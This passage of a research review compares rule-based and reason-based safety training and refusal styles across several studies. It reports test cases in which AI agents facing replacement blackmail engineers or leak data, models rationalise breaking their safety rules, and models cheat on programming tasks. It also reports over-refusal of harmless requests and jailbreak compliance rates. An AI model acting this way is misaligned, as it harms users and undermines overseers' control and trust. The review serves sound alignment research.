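A refusal in the style that the rules prescribe is therefore slight evidence that the model wasn't trained with them. A large sample of refusals could distinguish these two models, but it wouldn't identify the training method, because training with rule-based rewards produced ideal refusals anywhere from 2.9% to 83.5% of the time when other weights and reward models were used.

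A model's refusal style may also come from the example answers used in fine-tuning. In the *Refuse without Refusal* experiments, rewording the refusal statements in these examples changed how often models answered harmless requests, even though the training used no reward.

Refusals reveal more about the written policy a model was trained to follow. GPT-4o's usual sentence contains only the apology and the statement of inability that OpenAI's 2024 policy required. Llama's usual sentence has no apology, so it would not have met that policy. The alternatives GPT-5 offers match the policy that replaced the 2024 one. A reader could have guessed the main points of both OpenAI policies from enough refusals.

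Guessing how a model was trained from its refusals would sometimes give the wrong answer, because models don't follow their training targets perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 presented the request as wrong in 82% of its refusals, although Anthropic's constitution lists unwanted moralizing as a fault. Someone working backward from these refusals might conclude that Anthropic wanted more disapproval than it does, though many of the test prompts were so serious that explaining a refusal almost requires saying that the act is harmful. Opus 4.6 also answered one request for child abuse material by giving the number of a US helpline. Earlier models from both companies also tended to assume that users were in the United States, so this response isn't evidence of either training method.

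Odd habits that no policy explains may be better clues to the reward. A stock phrase of reassurance, for example, could suggest a reward model that scored warmth too highly. But it could also come from the example answers, and outsiders cannot check which. Users could see that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, but only OpenAI, which knew what it had rewarded, could trace the habit to its cause.

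## Whether rules and reasons generalize differently

No training set contains every request, so a model has to apply what it learned to requests its developers didn't anticipate. The propositions in OpenAI's 2024 method list what a refusal should contain but don't explain why. Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance, because the company expects a model to act better in unfamiliar situations if it knows the reasons. If that is right, two models could refuse familiar requests in the same words but respond differently to unfamiliar ones.

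Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, set out both sides of this dispute before testing them. The case for teaching reasons is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when the rule doesn't cover a case. Suppose a user says her neighbor is traveling and has asked her to fix his wifi because his security camera has gone offline. A model that has learned only to refuse help with other people's networks would refuse, while one that has learned that the rule protects the neighbor's privacy could see that he wants the help. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that judgment should in principle cope better with social change than fixed rules do.

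The argument for detailed rules is that they cover more cases, while values may be too vague to constrain a model in new ones. The user may be lying about her neighbor, and a model that reasons from a rule's purpose can justify either helping or refusing. A more specific rule could settle this, for example by allowing help with restarting a router but not with bypassing its password.

In the original reinforcement learning stages of both companies' methods, the policy model never read the rules. A developer can include reasons in the documents or example answers that the model trains on, or in the instructions for the judge that produces the reward. Studies differ in which of these they change, so they don't all test the same thing.

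### Adding reasons or adding rules

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues shows how stated reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples. They wrote two policies with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but justified one by affordability and the other by American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one policy, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American political opinions. The cheese conversations fit either value, so the difference must have come from the documents. But the documents had less effect without the conversations.

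The team then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers in the same kind of test. Training on documents and then on example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on example conversations that included written reasoning, in the style of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more example conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero with or without the documents, so the benefit of the documents may partly be that fewer examples are needed.

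These results show that documents about a policy help, but not whether the policy should contain reasons. To test that, the team wrote three policies with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the team used the same amount of training text for all three, so neither addition could improve the results just by giving the model more text.

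Both additions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They differed more on what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Policy | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is fairly good evidence for giving reasons, though it covers only one kind of failure, and on Qwen3 there was little misuse left for either addition to remove. The explanations were meant to show both why a rule exists and why the model should follow it. The evidence also doesn't separate these two effects, so the second could have discouraged misuse even if the first did nothing.

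In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) found less difference between reasons and subrules. They had Qwen3.6-27B generate its own safety training data. The model wrote thousands of dilemmas, answered each one 16 times with a written policy in view, judged the answers, and then trained on the best ones. The team compared several policies, including one that explained its principles and one that divided them into subrules. Both were adapted from the policies in *Model Spec Midtraining*, with principles about helpfulness added.

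Policies with explanations and policies with subrules performed about equally well on tests of harmful requests, blackmail, power-seeking and flattery. A policy containing only the titles of its principles helped less. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations improve generalization, but it may only show that detail does, since the subrules worked about as well.

When the team removed the policy's principles about helpfulness, misconduct fell the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. An explained policy can therefore still make a model overcautious if all its explanations are about avoiding harm.

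### Examples that explain themselves

Kutasov and colleagues changed the example answers instead of the policy. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which a model resisted temptation reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. The small reduction was surprising because the transcripts closely resembled the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

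The team then generated new transcripts, giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model learned only from the resulting answers. The model in the new transcripts behaved just as well as before, but it discussed its values and obligations more. In one, it explained that changing performance data would be falsification, objected to the unfair way its performance was measured, and planned to raise the problem through proper channels. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

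The reasons may not account for all of the gap between 15% and 3%. The extra instructions also told the model to respect rules and leave final decisions to people, so the new answers could have demonstrated better conduct as well as better explanations. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because the team got similar results after cutting some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

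The team's dataset of advice on users' ethical dilemmas strengthens the case for reasons, because the model giving the advice never had an incentive to misbehave itself. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice matched the results of the best larger datasets, and the model also did better on a broader test of misconduct. Imitating the right action can't easily explain this, because the examples contained no such action. The most plausible explanation is that the ethical reasoning in the advice carried over.

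All of the explanations in these datasets were in the visible answer, not in hidden reasoning. The results are therefore relevant to refusal style, because under OpenAI's 2024 rules a model was supposed to leave such explanations out.

### What this suggests about terse refusals

The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" shows the right action without giving a reason. If training on refusals works like training on the Anthropic transcripts, a model trained only on such refusals would learn less about which requests to refuse than one trained on refusals that include reasons. But avoiding blackmail and refusing a request are different skills, and a terse refusal contains much less information than a transcript of a model completing its work honestly.

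*Refuse without Refusal* provides more direct evidence. Its researchers fine-tuned models on the refusal statements from 256 answers to harmful requests, on the explanations, or on both. They also compared generic explanations ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal") with specific ones ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"). The table shows how many harmless but alarming questions the models then answered, using XSTest, and how many harmful requests they complied with on one test:

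| Training answers | Harmless answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answered, Mistral 7B | Harmful answered, Llama | Harmful answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Statement and explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Generic explanation only | 66% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
| Specific explanation only | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

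Adding an explanation to a terse refusal made over-refusal slightly worse, contrary to the hypothesis about reasons. Removing the fixed opening statement had a much larger effect, and it reduced over-refusal. The problem seems to be the use of a fixed opening, regardless of its content. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama's score on the harmless questions fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

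A model can also associate a stock sentence with a single word. In another version, the researchers added the refusal statement only when a harmful request contained the word "shoot." The model then answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting photographs, compared with 88% without any statements. Adding the statement to requests with other words, such as "kill" or "steal," didn't lower the share of these questions it answered.

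The comparison between generic and specific explanations fits the hypothesis better. Neither kind included a fixed refusal statement, and models trained on specific explanations answered 14 percentage points more of the harmless questions than those trained on generic ones. They also complied with slightly more harmful requests. Naming the act and its danger seems to help a model tell a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful.

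Explanations also helped against jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get around a model's safety training. Models trained on bare statements complied with an average of 25% (Llama) and 27% (Mistral) of jailbreaks across four tests. The rates were 20% and 15% with explanations alone, and 21% and 16% with both parts. Training on terse refusals therefore worked less well than training on explained ones against jailbreaks, but it worked better on harmless questions if the explained refusals began with the same stock sentence.

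These were small models with little safety training and no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's large RBR model answered 97% of the harmless requests in its human evaluation, although its reward favored terse refusals. Its training included many harmless prompts and rewarded answering them, which may have prevented the problem.

A model can get better at refusing without training on any refusals. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for a model on synthetic text that reflected a constitution and contained no harmful requests. The add-ons made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. Developers can adjust their strength, but stronger settings also make the model answer fewer harmless requests. This supports the idea that general principles can affect refusals, though the comparison didn't separate the effect of a constitution's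 reasons from that of its rules.

### When later training rewards breaking the rules

The clearest negative result for including reasons comes from Khursheed and colleagues, who trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of their five-rule constitution. The first version contained no reasons. In the second, the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. In the third, the other rules follow from the pro-American one, so the model should avoid harm because "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI."

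The team then gave the models further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules, either by answering certain harmful requests or by cheating on programming tasks. The constitutional training slowed the shift toward answering harmful requests but did not prevent it, and the models answered them about equally often whichever version they had learned. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay didn't come from that rule or the reason for it. In the programming experiment, the team tested only the second and third versions, and their results differed no more than those of repeated training runs.

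The models still remembered their rules, but before nearly all of their harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon." The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, argued this way before only about a third of its harmful answers. Giving the model a reason for its rules did not make such arguments rarer. This complicates the claim that reasons prevent misuse of policy, because reasons had nearly eliminated much the same failure in the Qwen models.

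The four studies that compared ways of presenting rules or reasons differ in several respects:

| Study | Model | Kind of reason | Test | Effect of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Values behind each rule | Unfamiliar situations | Less policy misuse than with subrules |
| Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Values behind each principle | Unfamiliar situations | About the same as subrules |
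| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethical explanations in answers | Situations like those in training, and unfamiliar ones | Much less misconduct |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | American interests | After rewards for breaking the rules | Little difference |

The most obvious explanation for the conflict is that the studies used different tests. Giving a model reasons may help it handle cases its training didn't cover, but may not preserve its behavior when a reward keeps favoring the opposite. Khursheed and colleagues similarly suggest that constitutional training survived later reinforcement learning in earlier studies because the rewards didn't favor breaking the rules.

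But the three constitutions made little difference even before the harmful rewards, so the test can't explain everything. On the blackmail test, the models with no reason or an assigned rule took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, while the model with the American reason took them about as often as the original. That small difference favors reasons, but it could easily be due to chance because the team trained only one model on each constitution.

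The choice of model may also matter. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-20b safety training, and the model partly followed the rules on harm, honesty and cheating before the experiment began. Its behavior therefore had less room to improve when it was given a reason.

The kind of reason probably matters more. An explanation that a rule protects people from injury helps a model decide whether a small weapon counts as serious harm, while one about the reputation of American AI barely helps. The model had learned this second explanation, since it cited American outcomes when the team asked it to justify its preferences. So the experiment is good evidence that not every motive makes a rule more robust, but weaker evidence about reasons that clarify the rule's purpose.

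### Different values and unrelated traits

Another way to test reasons is to change the values behind a refusal while keeping the training method the same. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions for *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. Three came from the main schools of ethics: consequentialism (judging actions by their outcomes), deontology (emphasizing duties) and virtue ethics (emphasizing good character). Under the other, called "Subordinate," the model was to serve human goals and accept human authority.

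For each constitution, a larger model criticized and rewrote harmful answers, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. The team then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 of the revised answers, along with 500 ordinary helpful ones. The training used no reward, so the constitutions could affect the model only through the revised answers. More than 90% of the original helpful-only model's responses to the safety test were unsafe, and all four constitutions reduced this share substantially.

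The team then asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics, and scored how well each model matched its own constitution on a scale from 2 to 8. The score combined two rankings. The first ranked the model's agreement with its intended outlook against its agreement with the other outlooks. The second ranked its agreement with that outlook against the other models' agreement with it. The consequentialist and virtue-ethics models each scored 8, the deontological model 6, and the Subordinate model 4.

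The Subordinate model's low score came mainly from hedging, as it rarely disagreed outright with statements about deferring to authority. The virtue-ethics score overstates the effect of training, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The consequentialist and deontological models provide better evidence, because each moved toward its own outlook and away from the other's, even though both had mostly learned from answers to the same harmful requests.

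The values also affected how safety training carried over to new subjects. The virtue-ethics model was the safest of the four after training on a broad range of harmful requests, but the consequentialist model was the safest on the same general test after training only on harassment. Even the worst of these narrowly trained models had a rate of unsafe responses about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. A constitution's content can therefore affect safety in ways that a test close to the training data wouldn't reveal. But all four constitutions expressed broad values, so the experiment doesn't show that such values work better than a list of rules.

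Safety can also improve when the training has no obvious connection to ethics. *Context Awareness*, a study of character training, used 11 versions of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, most of them trained to have a particular personality, such as humorous, poetic or mathematical. It then fine-tuned them on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, a problem known as emergent misalignment.

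After this fine-tuning, a model without character training gave seriously misaligned answers to 7.0% of general questions. The rate was 4.4% for the humorous model and 4.8% for a sycophantic one. Even a model trained on a constitution that described misaligned behavior had a slightly lower rate than the model without character training, at 6.0%. The rate was lowest, at 3.8%, for a model trained on a custom constitution that taught it to distinguish a training example from a statement of its own values.

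A joke-telling personality gives a model no moral reason to avoid harmful medical advice, so something else must have protected these models. The researchers suggest that character training teaches a model to judge what a message means in its context. A simpler possibility is that the extra training on ordinary conversations made the models harder to change, since the comparison model had no equivalent training. Either explanation would complicate research on constitutions, because a constitution could make a model more robust even if the reasons in it had no effect.

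The protection also depended on the model and the training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personalities helped, but sarcasm, which had helped on Qwen, made misalignment far worse. The mathematical Qwen model was among the best after medical training but did slightly worse than the untrained one after financial training (5.2% compared with 4.5%).

### Changing the reward

None of the results so far shows whether a reward made of narrow questions generalizes differently from one based on broad principles. Two studies of AI agents come closer because they changed the reward itself.

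Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained models that use tools such as web search and file management. They compared three rewards:

- A rubric with a separate checklist for each task, covering the choice of tools, the information passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. Program code checked most of the items, and a fixed set of weights combined the scores.
- Three simple yes-or-no checks: whether the model used a tool, whether all the tools it used were safe, and whether it refused.
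- A single verdict of safe or unsafe from a guard model, which is a model trained to detect harmful content.

OpenAI's rule-based reward combines many weighted judgments, so despite its name it is closer to the rubric than to the simple checks. The table shows the average risk over four tests and the score on the one test made up of openly harmful requests. Lower is better in every column.

| Reward | Average risk, Qwen3-8B | Average risk, Qwen3-14B | Harmful requests, Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests, Qwen3-14B |
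|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7% | 54.8% | 52.9 | 57.8 |
| Rubric | 15.9% | 24.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple checks | 24.2% | 26.4% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 27.7% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The rubric did best on average, but by less than 3 points on the larger model. The three rewards did almost equally well on openly harmful requests, probably because a simple reward for refusing is enough when the model should obviously refuse. The rubric's advantage was in less obvious situations. For example, when a user asked an agent to clear "unnecessary files," most of the other models deleted files, while the rubric-trained model asked for confirmation first.

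The simpler rewards also failed completely on a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash. After training with either of them, the model produced repetitive text or stopped using tools, and two further attempts had the same result. Training with the rubric left it working normally and reduced its average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues compared narrow and broad questions more directly in their study of self-generated training. One reward used a rubric of about five to eight items written for the particular dilemma. In an example about a research assistant with permission for a single analysis, one item was whether the assistant planned to keep an old dataset afterward. The other reward checked the response against the written policy one section at a time. The same Qwen model answered both kinds of question with a yes or no, and its answers fed directly into the reward.

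The two rewards had different strengths. On a test of harmful requests to agents, training with the rubric alone lowered the original model's harm score from 22.6 to 16.1, while training with the policy sections alone raised it to 26.7. But the rubric alone did little to prevent blackmail and similar misconduct. Multiplying the two rewards worked best, lowering the harm score to 14.9 and the rate of misconduct from 79.1% to 9.0%.

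Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the broad questions made harmful compliance worse. The questions may have been too easy to satisfy. In a pilot with simpler prompts, the judge rated every response written with the policy in view as already following it. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a prompt when all the responses to it get the same score, and a reward that rarely distinguishes between responses may mostly add noise. Narrow questions about the facts of each dilemma would separate good answers from bad ones more often.

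This is the closest available test of specific and broad rewards, and it suggests that each covers something the other misses. But its setup differs substantially from the two companies' methods. Both rewards used separate yes-or-no judgments, without pairwise comparisons or a distilled reward model. The study also tested a version of Constitutional AI, which did worse than the combined method, but that version included only the critique-and-revision stage and used simpler training prompts. Neither this study nor the one by Loye and colleagues measured how the models worded their refusals, and none of the experiments on rules and reasons compares a proposition-graded reward with constitutional feedback on refusals.
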